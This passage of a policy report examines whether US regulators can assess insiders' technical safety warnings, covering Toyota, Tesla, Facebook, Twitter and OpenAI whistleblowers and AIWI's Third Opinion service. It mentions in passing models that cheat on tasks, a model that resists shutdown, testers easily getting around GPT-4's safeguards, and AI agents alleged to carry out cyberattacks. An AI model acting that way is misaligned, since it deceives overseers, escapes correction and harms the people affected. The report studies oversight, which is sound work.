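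The burden of proof mattered too, as it would have under the hypothetical rule about GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. NASA would not name the electronics as a cause unless it could demonstrate a failure, whereas a civil jury only has to decide which explanation is more likely. The jury can infer a software fault from weaknesses in the code and the lack of a better explanation.

Barr's team also had more time than NASA to examine the code. NASA's study took ten months and covered wiring, sensors and interference as well as software. Barr submitted his long report 15 months after he began, and he could build on what NASA had published.

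Neither team could establish what the software had done in Bookout's car. NASA observed that no tool could capture the state of the software just before an incident. Barr could therefore show that a dangerous failure was possible, but not that it had happened on that road in 2007. NASA had looked for a dangerous path and found none, but this did not prove that none existed.

Outsiders had little evidence for deciding between them. Safety Research & Strategies (2011) complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for independent experts to work out how the government had reached its conclusions. Barr testified publicly, but his full report and the code stayed secret. The plaintiffs had hired him, which is a reason for caution, although Toyota's lawyers could cross-examine him and call their own witnesses. NASA's engineers never had to defend their work against a hostile expert who had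 read the same code.

The disagreement weakens the case for relying on hired experts. NHTSA had investigative authority, access to Toyota's code and some of the best engineers in government, but another team of experts later disputed the answer it got. Expert help made the question much narrower, but officials still had to decide how much doubt to accept.

### The National Academies' advice

The National Academies committee reported in 2012, before the Oklahoma trial. It judged that the complaints, crash recorder data and NASA's results justified NHTSA's decision to close the electronics investigation. It was more worried about the future, because NHTSA had struggled with electronic throttles, which were relatively simple and mature, and carmakers were now connecting many more systems to one another.

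The Transportation Research Board study recommended a standing panel of outside specialists in software, systems engineering, electronics and human factors to advise NHTSA on regulations, research and defect investigations. It also recommended a full review of the skills the defects office would need, more NHTSA involvement in the industry's technical standards, and crash recorders in all new vehicles.

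The committee thought it unrealistic for NHTSA to employ every kind of specialist, and it declined to say how many engineers the agency should hire until NHTSA had decided what they would do. It described the Federal Aviation Administration to show how much a more hands-on system would require. The FAA reviews aircraft designs before production, with test pilots, inspectors and engineers in more than two dozen offices, and still leaves much of the detailed checking to senior engineers at the manufacturers.

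A standing panel, unlike experts hired for a single case, could tell investigators early on that a complaint deserves a closer look. NHTSA brought in NASA only after Congress had intervened. But the panel could advise only on what staff brought to it, so an official would still have to recognize a tip as a software problem.

In its *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control (ETC) Systems* (2011), NHTSA had already planned to keep its staff informed about new technology and to hire more people with expertise in vehicle electronics, "as agency needs dictate and funding permits". Because of that condition, the plan is poor evidence of what NHTSA can do in 2026, when it oversees software that can steer a car.

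### Lukasz Krupski and the Tesla recall

Toyota's critics were mostly drivers, lawyers and outside engineers, whereas Lukasz Krupski worked for Tesla, in Norway. He passed internal files to the German newspaper *Handelsblatt*, which began publishing stories about them in May 2023. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million vehicles in the United States over Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, which steers and controls speed while the driver is supposed to keep watch. NHTSA was concerned that the system did too little to stop drivers from misusing it, and Tesla addressed this with a software update.

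The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports insiders at AI companies, has published a collection of whistleblower cases. When it announced the collection, the group claimed that one insider's safety reports to US regulators contributed to a recall of 2 million vehicles and triggered federal investigations into self-driving technology. The description fits Krupski, the only Tesla employee among the six people the group named.

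There is little evidence for the claim. AIWI's announcement does not identify which reports reached NHTSA, when they arrived or what the agency did with them. The group drew on public sources and did not ask the companies to corroborate them. Its short profile of Krupski describes his safety concerns and his treatment by Tesla but does not mention the recall or a regulator.

The dates also suggest a smaller role for Krupski. NHTSA opened its Autopilot investigation in August 2021, after several Teslas had hit emergency vehicles stopped at the roadside. The *Handelsblatt* stories came almost two years later, so they cannot have started it. Krupski could still have helped the investigators by pointing them to documents or suggesting better questions to ask Tesla. That contribution is plausible but unproven without an NHTSA record that relied on his material or a statement from one of the agency's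 investigators.

Krupski suffered serious consequences whether or not he influenced the recall. According to AIWI, Tesla put him under surveillance and sanctioned him. He won two legal cases and received about £10,000 but remains unemployed.

### Powers, knowledge and proof

NHTSA's position differed in the two episodes mainly on comprehension and remedy.

| Question | Toyota's throttle software | Tesla's Autopilot |
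|---|---|---|
| Did NHTSA have authority? | Yes, over any safety defect | Yes, over any safety defect |
| Could it understand the concern? | Not the software, without NASA | Enough to act on driver misuse, but its grasp of the software is unclear |
| Could it check independently? | Largely, with the code, cars and crash recorders, but no record of what the software had done | Partly, because crashes happen on public roads |
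| Did it have a remedy? | Yes for the pedals and mats, but it had no proven software defect to correct | Yes, a recall carried out by software update |

The Autopilot recall may have needed less software expertise than the Toyota inquiry. An agency can see from crashes that drivers are not paying attention, and it can demand stronger warnings without knowing how the software recognizes a parked fire engine. An insider who brings NHTSA crash reports or customer complaints gives its investigators the kind of evidence they already know how to use. They would find a warning about a hidden flaw in the code harder to evaluate and, judging by the Toyota inquiry, would probably need outside help.

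An agency overseeing frontier AI would find NHTSA's legal standard difficult to meet. The standard allows action against failures that are only likely to happen, but NHTSA judges that likelihood from complaints, repair records and crashes involving cars already on the road. An insider warning about an unreleased model would have no comparable records from public use to support the claim.

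## Safety complaints sent to the SEC from Facebook, Twitter and OpenAI

No US agency can order a social network or an AI developer to recall a dangerous product, the way NHTSA can order a carmaker to recall a car. Insiders at Facebook, Twitter and OpenAI took their concerns to the SEC instead, although its job is to protect investors and it cannot make a product safer. The SEC was a practical choice because in 2010, after the Madoff scandal, Congress gave it a whistleblower programme with rewards, legal protection and confidentiality that few other agencies can match.

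### What the SEC offers a whistleblower

When a case leads to sanctions of more than $1 million, the SEC pays 10% to 30% of the money it collects to the people whose information led to the case. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) states that the information must be original and that whistleblowers must volunteer it before the SEC asks for it. Independent analysis can count as original, so an outsider like Harry Markopolos might qualify today.

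The SEC can also pay more to people who help its staff understand complex transactions. In one case from fiscal 2025, a whistleblower explained dealings among many entities, identified key witnesses and helped staff prepare subpoenas. An AI insider could give similar help to lawyers who have never read a model evaluation. The fiscal 2025 whistleblower received nothing, however, because the SEC had not collected any money by the time of its final order.

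The law also forbids employers from retaliating against whistleblowers and lets whistleblowers sue in federal court for double back pay. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that this protection covers only people who have reported to the SEC, so an employee who complains only to managers is not protected. A whistleblower can remain anonymous by filing through a lawyer, and the SEC must generally keep the person's identity confidential.

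These terms attract many tips. The figures below come from the SEC, Mondaq's *Top Takeaways From The Annual Report On The SEC's Whistleblower Program* and National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results*. The SEC's fiscal year ends on 30 September.

| Fiscal year | Tips | Tips from the same two people | Awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,354 | nearly 7,000 | about $600 million |
| 2024 | 24,980 | over 14,000 | $255 million |
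| 2025 | about 27,000 | about 12,000 | about $60 million, to 48 people |
| 2026 | about 26,000 | none given | over $158 million, to 65 people |

The total rose by only 8% in 2025, but without the two prolific senders it rose by more than a third, from about 11,000 to about 15,000. The SEC's headcount fell by 17% in the same year, according to the *Whistleblower Blog* of Outten & Golden, a law firm for whistleblowers. The SEC's annual report gives no staff number for the whistleblower office. The SEC (2026) says its enforcement division has since hired lawyers, accountants, technologists and data specialists, but not how many of each.

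An AI safety complaint would be unusual among the tips the SEC receives. In 2025 whistleblowers classed 28% of tips as market manipulation and 27% as fraud in selling investments. They classed only 11% as corporate disclosures and financial results, the most natural category for a complaint that an AI company had misdescribed its safety tests.

### Turning a danger into a securities case

A whistleblower who wants the SEC to act on a danger usually has to show that the company deceived investors about it. The SEC's lawyers would look for a false or misleading statement about something material, made in connection with the sale of shares or other securities. For the most serious charges, they would also have to show that the company misled investors knowingly or recklessly.

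*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) explains that courts treat a fact as material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. For an event that may never happen, courts weigh its probability against its size. Suppose an AI company is worth $100 billion and there is a 2% chance that thieves will steal its best model, which would cost the company $20 billion. The expected loss is $400 million, or 0.4% of the company's value. Courts have set no fixed cut-off, so lawyers could still argue over whether the risk is material.

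A company that misreports a failed safety test has made a false statement, but if it never mentions the test, the case against it is much harder to make, even when the danger is material. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2024 that silence breaks the SEC's main rule against misleading statements only if it makes something the company did say misleading. Courts also tend to treat a promise such as "we take safety seriously" as too vague to be false.

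The SEC's AI cases so far have mostly concerned crude deceptions. In February 2025 it created a Cyber and Emerging Technologies Unit, whose targets include fraud involving AI. By March 2026 the agency had brought only one AI-related fraud case under its current chairman, Paul Atkins, according to Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026). Legal 500's *Three New SEC Cases Show Continued Scrutiny Of AI-washing Claims* (2026) describes three more from August and September 2026. None of them required the SEC to work out what an advanced model could do. One defendant advertised AI trading signals with 98% accuracy but allegedly made no trades at all. Another rented out trading bots that, the SEC says, did not exist. The third was a start-up that allegedly invented a customer waiting list for its marketplace of AI models.

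The agency is now looking at larger companies, but mainly at their finances. David Woodcock, its enforcement director, said in October 2026 that the SEC was examining AI companies' disclosures, as investors feared a bubble fed by circular deals (Prentice, 2026, *US SEC's top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*). The law firm Gesmer Updegrove expects questions about revenue, financing and spending on data centres (*SEC Warns AI Companies Over Misleading Disclosures*, 2026). The SEC also has a new Office of Super Intelligence and Analytics, whose staff use AI to search documents and spot suspicious trading. An insider could easily mistake it for a body that assesses AI models.

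Each of the three filings had to connect a safety concern to a law that the SEC enforces.

| Filing | Concern | Claim made to the SEC |
|---|---|---|
| Frances Haugen, Facebook, 2021 | The company's products harmed teenagers and spread hatred | Facebook's public statements contradicted its own research |
| Peiter Zatko, Twitter, 2022 | Weak security exposed users' data to hackers and foreign agents | Twitter misled investors about its security and its spam accounts |
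| Anonymous whistleblowers, OpenAI, 2024 | Staff could not safely warn anyone about AI risks | OpenAI's contracts broke an SEC rule |

### Frances Haugen's documents

Haugen was a product manager who worked on political misinformation at Facebook. She left in May 2021 with tens of thousands of pages of internal documents, and her lawyers filed at least eight complaints with the SEC.

One complaint concerned hate speech. Facebook said publicly that its software found more than 90% of the hate speech it removed before any user reported it. According to an estimate in an internal document, the company took action against as little as 3% to 5% of the hate speech on the site. Both figures could be accurate. Suppose users publish 1,000 hateful posts and Facebook removes 40, including 38 that its software found first. Facebook has then removed 4% of the hateful posts, and its software found 95%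 of the ones it removed.

An official who did not ask what each percentage was a share of might think the figures flatly contradicted each other, which Facebook could easily explain away. The better legal question was whether Facebook had given investors a false impression by publishing only the flattering figure. A lawyer can answer that without building a hate speech detector, but has to notice that the percentages are shares of different totals.

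Haugen's documents also included a slide reporting that Instagram, which Facebook owns, made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. The company replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems. The SEC could have built a case by comparing what executives knew with what they told the public, without deciding how much harm Instagram does. But if it had won, it could have imposed a penalty and required more accurate statements, and Instagram itself could have stayed the same.

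Haugen thought the government needed more expertise of its own. She told a Senate subcommittee in October 2021 that nearly everyone trained to understand these systems had learned inside the companies. She wanted a new regulator where someone like her could work for a few years after leaving the industry.

That autumn Facebook told investors that it faced government investigations and requests about Haugen's allegations. The SEC has not announced a case based on them. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, were examining whether the documents showed a breach of Facebook's 2019 privacy settlement. State attorneys general opened an investigation into Instagram a few weeks after she testified, and in 2023 dozens of states sued the company over harm to young users. The states relied largely on consumer protection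 law, so they did not have to show that anyone had deceived shareholders.

### Peiter Zatko and the limits of the FTC

Zatko, a well-known hacker who also goes by "Mudge", was Twitter's head of security until the company fired him in January 2022. That July he sent complaints to the SEC, the FTC and the Justice Department. He alleged that about half of Twitter's 500,000 servers ran outdated software and that about half of its employees had access to sensitive live systems. Twitter called his account inaccurate and said it had dismissed him for poor performance.

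Twitter's security problem fell more clearly under the FTC's authority than the SEC's. After hackers broke into Twitter accounts in 2009, the FTC imposed an order requiring the company to maintain a comprehensive security programme and pay for regular outside assessments. If Zatko was right, Twitter had broken that order, whether or not its investors knew about the security problem.

The FTC had authority, but Zatko doubted that it could check what Twitter told it. According to his complaint, when the agency asked whether Twitter deleted the data of users who closed their accounts, the company answered that it "deactivated" the accounts. Deactivating an account closes it to the user but may leave the data on Twitter's servers, and an official without technical training could miss the difference.

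In September 2022 Zatko told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the FTC was "a little over their head" compared with the size of the technology companies. He said the FTC let companies "grade their own homework", because assessments relied on what the companies said in interviews and too little on measurements. He also said Twitter feared France's data protection regulator far more, since the company could treat a one-off American fine as a cost of doing business.

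Zatko had just left Twitter on bad terms, so his criticism calls for some caution. But he was describing how FTC inspections looked from inside the company, a view that regulators seldom get. The weakness he described was as much in the FTC's methods as in its staff. An agency could require a list of servers and the software on each one, and have a contractor test a sample, without employing many security engineers.

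The SEC brought a similar claim in 2023, when it sued SolarWinds, a software company that Russian hackers had breached, for misleading investors about its security. In July 2024 a judge dismissed most of the case but let the SEC pursue a claim over a statement on the company's website about passwords and access controls, which internal messages appeared to contradict. The ruling suggests that a specific technical statement can support a fraud case, but the SEC dropped the remaining claims in November 2025 without proving them at trial.

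Zatko's complaint is not known to have led to any public enforcement case by the SEC or the FTC. The FTC did question Twitter about its compliance with the security order, and its inquiry continued after Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022. Musk's mass layoffs gave the agency new reasons to question Twitter's compliance, so it is hard to tell how much Zatko's complaint influenced the inquiry.

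### Daniel Kokotajlo and the "Right to Warn" letter

The OpenAI complaint arose from exit agreements that barred departing employees from criticising the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked there for two years, mainly on forecasting, announced in April 2024 that he had resigned. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* recounts that he refused to sign the agreement, though he risked losing shares worth an estimated $1.7 million to $2 million, about 85% of his family's net worth.

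The agreements also barred signatories from disclosing that the agreements existed. More than 500 people may have signed. The terms became public only after Kokotajlo's refusal and an investigation by the news site Vox on 17 May. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would not cancel any former employee's vested shares. OpenAI also promised to remove the non-disparagement clauses from its standard agreements and to release most former staff from them.

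Kokotajlo remained free to criticise OpenAI, but he was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining. On 4 June he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI.

*Written Testimony of William Saunders* (Saunders, 2024) reproduces the letter, which asked companies to accept four principles. Companies would stop punishing criticism about risk, support a culture of open criticism, create an anonymous process for reporting concerns, and not retaliate against people who go public with confidential information after other processes have failed. The signatories accepted that staff should use the anonymous process first if it was adequate. They wanted reports to go to the company's board, to regulators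 and to an independent organisation "with relevant expertise", so their plan did not depend on regulators understanding every report alone.

### What the OpenAI complaint asked the SEC to decide

Within weeks, whistleblowers from OpenAI filed a formal complaint with the SEC. On 1 July they wrote to Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, asking him to enforce the agency's rules on non-disclosure agreements "swiftly and aggressively". According to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*, the letter represented "one or more anonymous and confidential" people, so it is not clear whether any of the open letter's signatories took part.

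The complaint relied on Rule 21F-17(a), which prohibits anyone from impeding a person who wants to tell SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule applies to private companies as well as listed ones. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 because its separation agreements required departing staff to give up whistleblower awards.

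The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements did the same. They also objected that the non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC, and that staff needed the company's consent to give confidential information to federal authorities. A lawyer could test each of these allegations by reading the contracts, and Business Insider's *Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC* (2024) reports that the whistleblowers had supplied documents to support their claims. The SEC did not have to decide whether OpenAI's models were dangerous, because the legality of the agreements did not depend on it.

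The agency had a lot of experience with such contracts. Mondaq counts a record 11 actions under the rule in fiscal 2024, including settlements with seven public companies over employment, separation and other agreements.

Senator Chuck Grassley, a long-standing supporter of whistleblowers, took up the complaint in a letter to Altman on 1 August (Grassley, 2024). The letter cited a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI had rushed the safety tests of its GPT-4o model to meet a launch date in May. Grassley's three questions were whether OpenAI had changed its agreements, how many employees had asked to disclose information to federal authorities, and how many SEC investigations the company had faced since 2023. None was about the tests. A senator's staff could check the answers without technical help, but would learn little about GPT-4o from them.

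No enforcement outcome is known. AIWI found no public disclosure of any direct action on the complaint, and the SEC told Business Insider that it does not comment on whether a submission exists. The confidentiality that protects whistleblowers also keeps outsiders from knowing whether the SEC investigated, closed the matter quietly or never opened it. Before the letter to Gensler, OpenAI had already promised to change its agreements, and this may have made a case seem less urgent. The SEC's priorities also changed under the Trump administration, and Debevoise reports that the agency has since put less emphasis on cases under the rule.

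Even a successful complaint would have left most of the open letter's concerns unaddressed, because Rule 21F-17(a) protects only communication with the SEC about securities law. An employee who wants to warn a biosecurity agency or the public about a legal but dangerous experiment is not covered. The federal AI whistleblower bill would partly close this gap.

William Saunders, who signed the open letter, told the Senate in September 2024 that for long periods he or hundreds of other OpenAI engineers could have bypassed access controls and stolen the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4. He contrasted this with OpenAI's public claims that it took security seriously. An SEC lawyer could have asked what the company had told its investors about security, but Saunders did not present the issue as a securities claim. He asked Congress for a clear point of contact, legal protection for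 insiders and mandatory testing by third parties.

### The case for judging AI by its economic effects

Strauss and colleagues would make much more use of the SEC. They think regulators should start from what AI does to a company's operations, customers and profits, and they criticise rules based on "arbitrary technical thresholds". Legislators, courts and investors already understand economic effects. An official applying a 24-hour limit to GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon would have to choose among METR's three estimates, whereas a $300 million loss from an outage would appear in the company's accounts.

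A rule the SEC introduced in 2023 requires listed companies to report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. Strauss and colleagues want a requirement for AI incidents modeled on it, plus a yearly account of how each company manages its AI risks. They believe the cybersecurity rule has made reports faster and easier to compare.

They also found signs that companies volunteer mostly good news. They collected 7,856 AI-related reports of corporate events, filed between November 2022 and September 2025. About two thirds of those they could classify were positive, and safety rarely came up. A small AI model classified the reports, so the exact share is uncertain. The figures also don't measure how many incidents the companies left out.

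When Strauss and colleagues wrote in October 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic were private and did not have to file these reports. A US company generally has to start filing once it has 2,000 shareholders of record, or 500 who are not wealthy or experienced enough to count as accredited investors. Employees paid in shares do not count, and a fund that pools many people's money can count as one shareholder. Strauss and colleagues would tighten these limits. A company would also have to file if it listed on a stock market. The SEC's rules against fraud already cover private companies.

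The proposal works less well for a danger that has not yet cost anyone money. A company would file the new incident report only if the incident had a meaningful effect on its business, and an alarming test result may not have one. Strauss and colleagues suggest that companies watch for changes in harmful outputs and in how easily users get around safeguards, but such changes would only prompt a company to consider whether it had something material to report.

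The materiality test can in principle cover future harm because it accounts for probability, but it measures harm to investors, who may bear little of the damage. Suppose the same $100 billion company has a model with a 1% chance of enabling an attack that does $200 billion of damage, and victims could recover only $5 billion from the company. The expected damage to society is $2 billion, five times the expected loss from the model theft. The expected cost to investors is $50 million, an eighth of the loss from the theft, so a company that ranked its risks by materiality would put the theft first.

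Investors might even welcome a dangerous capability. A model that is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software is valuable to customers, so a frank report of this ability could raise the company's share price.

The approach still requires technical judgement. Someone has to estimate the 1% and the $200 billion, and under a disclosure rule the company makes the first estimate. An SEC official who wanted to challenge that estimate would need the same evidence and expertise as one enforcing a technical threshold. A challenge would be easier after an accident, when the official could measure the losses.

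Strauss and colleagues acknowledge that no disclosure regime will fix every AI risk, but their proposal could help with some. A yearly account of safety practices would replace vague assurances with specific statements that insiders could compare with what the company did, and that insurers, journalists and other agencies could check. But an agency that wanted to stop a dangerous release would need a different law. California's attorney general relied on public nuisance and unfair competition law when he sued OpenAI in November 2026 over cyberattacks by its AI agents, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. He did not need to show that the company had misled an investor.

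## What AI company staff expect from government, and the Third Opinion advice service

The whistleblowers who wrote to the SEC thought telling an agency was worth the risk, but other insiders may keep quiet because they expect nothing to come of it. In August 2025, Karl Koch, founder of the support group AIWI, described a survey of frontier AI staff in which no respondent had much faith in government (*The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, The Cognitive Revolution podcast).

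### The survey of insiders

| Subject | Koch's summary of the answers |
|---|---|
| Government | Every respondent had little or no confidence that it would act on or understand a report |
| Their own judgement | About half had low confidence in their ability to assess a risk |
| Outside help | Over 90% knew of no organisation that supports whistleblowers |
| Their employer's rules | 55% worked for a company that claims to have a whistleblowing policy, but did not know it existed or where to find it |

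Koch asked listeners to imagine a researcher who studies the inner workings of models, finds something confusing, and has to explain it to a state attorney general. Some insiders would not know where to start. One respondent would not contact the government without knowing the right person or agency, and respondents strongly supported a single dedicated channel.

These were interim results. AIWI had sent a separate survey link for each company through its own network and later added a public call for responses, which was still open when Koch spoke. He gave no sample size, but eleven people could have produced every figure in the table, since 10 out of 11 is 91% and 6 out of 11 is 55%. AIWI did not pick respondents at random. If it had picked eleven insiders that way and all of them distrusted the government, the true share among their colleagues could still be as low as about 76%, which is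 a large majority.

The recruitment method could bias the figures in different directions. People in touch with a whistleblower group may be more worried or more sceptical of authority than their colleagues, so the survey may overstate distrust of government. But they should also be more likely to have heard of a support organisation, so ignorance of these organisations is probably at least as common across the industry as among those surveyed.

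The answer about government is also hard to interpret because a respondent who thinks officials would understand the problem but have no power over it could give the same answer as one who thinks they would not understand it. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, introduced the result as a lack of confidence that regulators would understand, "let alone" act, but Koch's own wording does not support putting comprehension first.

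The survey measures what insiders expect, which may differ from what officials can do. Koch did not say whether any respondent had ever tried to report to an agency.

AIWI has since developed a more careful survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. Staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta can take part. Respondents do not have to name their employer, so AIWI includes questions that only an insider should be able to answer and looks for contradictory responses. AIWI has promised a report, but it was still recruiting respondents in June 2026.

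### Advice before a formal report

Insiders' doubts about their own judgement may matter as much as their doubts about government. Koch said that a senior safety employee at one company rated self-doubt as an extremely high barrier to speaking up. Junior staff often rated it lower, though Koch warned that his sample was limited. Another insider feared turning minor issues into major crises.

Labenz had been in this position himself in late 2022, when he was one of a few dozen outsiders testing GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release. The company gave the testers a version that was supposed to refuse harmful requests, but they easily got around its safeguards. OpenAI would not tell him what standard the model had to meet before launch. He did not consider going to a regulator at first, and doubts he would have gone anyway, because he could not think of one that would have any sense of what was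 going on.

He asked friends who worked on AI safety whether he was overreacting. They found his account concerning, and one suggested he contact OpenAI's board. The board member he spoke to did not seem to know much about GPT-4. OpenAI then removed him from the testing programme on the grounds that he had talked to people outside the company.

William Saunders, the former OpenAI engineer, wanted insiders to be able to get informal feedback from an expert before making a formal report. MIT Technology Review's *Why We Need an AI Safety Hotline* (2024) proposed a hotline based on this idea. The day after it was published, Saunders told the Senate that communication with insiders had to be "safe and easy".

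A hotline could help a non-technical regulator by reducing the number of mistaken reports. Suppose 100 insiders have concerns and 10 of them have found a serious problem. If all 100 file reports, nine out of ten will be false alarms. If an expert first persuades 80 of the other 90 that nothing is wrong, the agency receives 20 reports, and half are serious. But the expert might also reassure someone who was right, and the agency could not correct that mistake because it would never hear about the case. The government would also have to find experts to answer the phone.

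### How Third Opinion works

AIWI responded by recruiting outside experts for each question. It launched Third Opinion on 12 December 2024, when it was still called OAISIS (OAISIS, *Third Opinion Launches To Help AI Professionals Evaluate Concerning Developments*, 2024). Koch said the group had developed the service with one of the OpenAI whistleblowers. It is free, and AIWI was still offering it in July 2026.

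AIWI's *Third Opinion* explains the process with an imaginary employee called Tom. His company does not publish the results of its model evaluations, and he is unsure whether that is wrong or he is overreacting. He sends the question "Should my lab publish their model evals?" through Tor, a network that hides where an internet connection comes from. He receives a code for logging back in, because AIWI keeps no email address for him and so cannot notify him.

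Tom's question is too broad for an expert to say much in reply, so AIWI's staff arrange an anonymous call and help him rewrite the question. He now asks what a company should consider when deciding whether to publish its results, when it should keep them private, and what leading companies have done in public. Tom suggests two researchers he would like to hear from, and AIWI knows of a third.

The researchers must agree to keep the matter confidential before they see the question. In the example, their answers take about three weeks. AIWI passes the answers to Tom, relays any follow-up questions, and deletes the conversation after 21 days of inactivity. Tom can drop the matter, argue for a change inside his company, or ask AIWI to put him in touch with a whistleblower organisation.

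Three weeks is a long time if the worry is about a model due for release next week, although AIWI offers to try to speed up the process. AIWI does not guarantee that it will find an expert or that the expert will be right. *Launching Third Opinion* also warns that a court could force AIWI to hand over conversations it has not yet deleted, which is another reason for users to leave out confidential facts.

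### What an expert can judge without confidential facts

An expert who does not know the facts of a case can still explain which facts would be worrying. The insider then compares that answer with what is happening at work. The first example below follows one in the launch post, and the others apply the same method to concerns that arose about OpenAI's models.

| What the insider can ask | What the insider has to compare with the answer |
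|---|---|
| Which non-disparagement terms are unusual or illegal in an exit agreement? | The wording of the company's contract |
| How should testers score a task on which the model cheated? | The scoring method the company used |
| What access controls should protect a valuable model from theft by staff? | Who can actually copy the files |

This works well when the insider knows the relevant fact and the expert can state a clear standard. An employee who asked about exit agreements could have learned that OpenAI's terms were abnormal without naming OpenAI. The scoring question is harder because good experts may disagree, but the insider would still learn from their disagreement that the company's headline number depends on a choice about scoring.

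The method works less well for new kinds of danger. AIWI tells users to consider whether a knowledgeable colleague who read the question could guess its source. Koch thinks perhaps a few thousand people worldwide are in a position to spot the most serious problems. A question about whether a model resists being shut down might have come from any of hundreds of them, but if it also describes the unusual training method that seems to cause the behaviour, it might point to a team of ten. To stay anonymous, the insider has to remove the details that make the discovery new, and the expert may then answer a more ordinary question.

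Insiders sometimes lack the facts too. A few weeks after Labenz left the testing programme, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and he saw that its safeguards were better than he had been led to expect. He concluded that OpenAI had better answers than it had been willing to give him. His friends knew only what he had told them, so they could not have corrected his impression, but an agency with the power to demand OpenAI's plans could have.

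A later stage removes some of these limits. If an insider still has concerns, AIWI can find them a lawyer who works for free, and their conversations with the lawyer are legally privileged. Koch said the experts could then join those conversations, where the law permits, to help the lawyer understand the technical details. Insiders had told him they expected lawyers, like regulators, not to understand their concerns. With this help, at least one person without technical training would have understood the report before it reached an agency.

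### Why insiders went to journalists

Third Opinion does not pass anything to an agency or the press without the insider's consent. Many insiders who go public now do so through the press. AIWI reviewed more than 70 cases and published 22. Six involve named whistleblowers, and in the other 16, insiders spoke anonymously to journalists between March 2025 and February 2026. Six of the anonymous cases concern OpenAI and five concern xAI.

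The named whistleblowers are Frances Haugen, Daniel Kokotajlo, Lukasz Krupski, Shane Jones of Microsoft, and two from Google: Jack Poulson, who resigned over a censored search engine for China, and Timnit Gebru, whom the company pushed out after executives blocked her research paper. AIWI found that all six had tried internal channels first and that some change at the company followed each time. About three quarters of SEC whistleblower award recipients had also raised the matter internally, according to AIWI's campaign post *Call on AI Companies*. But the six cases are weak evidence of an average whistleblower's chances of bringing about change, because a case that changed nothing is less likely to become well known.

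AIWI concludes from its collection that anonymous reporting is "far outpacing" public disclosure. But AIWI relied on public sources, so the collection would not include a confidential tip to the SEC from the same twelve months. It therefore cannot show that insiders prefer journalists to regulators.

The disclosures offer some evidence about why insiders went to the press. If the main reason was that officials would not understand them, most of the cases should be technically difficult, but only one of the five described in AIWI's announcement clearly is. In that case, insiders reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut its safety evaluations from months to days and had tested earlier versions of models instead of the ones it released. An official would need technical help to judge how much a shorter test could miss.

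A lawyer could understand the other four without knowing how a model works. In one, workers said xAI's chatbot had produced sexual abuse images of children, while the company had filed no reports in 2024 with the national centre that collects such reports. In another, an internal Meta document allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" exchanges with minors. The remaining two concerned a Pentagon contract and a tool that OpenAI used to trace leaks.

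A more likely reason is that insiders saw no better route. According to AIWI, internal channels in all 16 cases were missing, inadequate or part of the problem. Some survey respondents thought a journalist was their only option for something important. Journalists can also report on matters outside any agency's jurisdiction. OpenAI could shorten its tests in 2025 without clearly breaking any US rule, so an agency might have had to turn the insider away.

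Press coverage can also bring in officials who do have authority. After the story about Meta's document, 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies and a Senate investigation began. The journalists had found the document, explained why it mattered and made it embarrassing to ignore, which saved officials much of the work of assessing a tip.

The insiders took a legal risk by going public. Koch said that US law gives almost no protection to people who do this, while EU law can protect them if a regulator has first failed to respond in time. A whistleblower who talks to a newspaper first may also lose an SEC reward, because the information may no longer count as original. Anonymous sources may also be identified. OpenAI's leak-tracing tool compared news articles with internal messages and files to work out which employees had seen the information.

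### Shane Jones and the Federal Trade Commission

Jones is one of the few AI insiders known to have taken a safety concern about a model's output to a federal agency. He found that Copilot Designer, Microsoft's image generator, could create violent and sexualised pictures. He raised this internally, then went public and took it to the FTC and the Senate.

His concern was far easier to check than most AI warnings. An FTC lawyer could have typed a request into the product and looked at the picture. But a single picture would not show how often the problem occurred, and one violent image in 10 harmless requests is much worse than one in 10,000. To estimate the rate, the agency would have had to run a few thousand ordinary requests, chosen with some care, and count the bad results. It would not have needed access to Microsoft's code.

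Microsoft later updated some of the safety features, and OpenAI publicly acknowledged the issue. AIWI attributes both to Jones's public escalation. Microsoft never withdrew the product, and AIWI does not mention any action by the FTC. Microsoft may have responded to the publicity, to the possibility of an investigation, or to what Jones had been telling his managers. The case shows that a fix can follow a public complaint, but it is not good evidence that the FTC could handle a technical report.

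### Thirty whistleblowers from other industries

Whistleblowers outside AI also commonly distrust officials. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines a random sample of cases from lists published by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a group that supports whistleblowers. The 30 cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. The researchers spent about 90 to 180 minutes on each, using interviews and news reports to fill in 58 fields.

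At least 90% of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they reported. Harry Markopolos was one of two clear exceptions. Half of the whistleblowers made their first report internally, but at least 83% made their last report to someone outside the organisation. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation.

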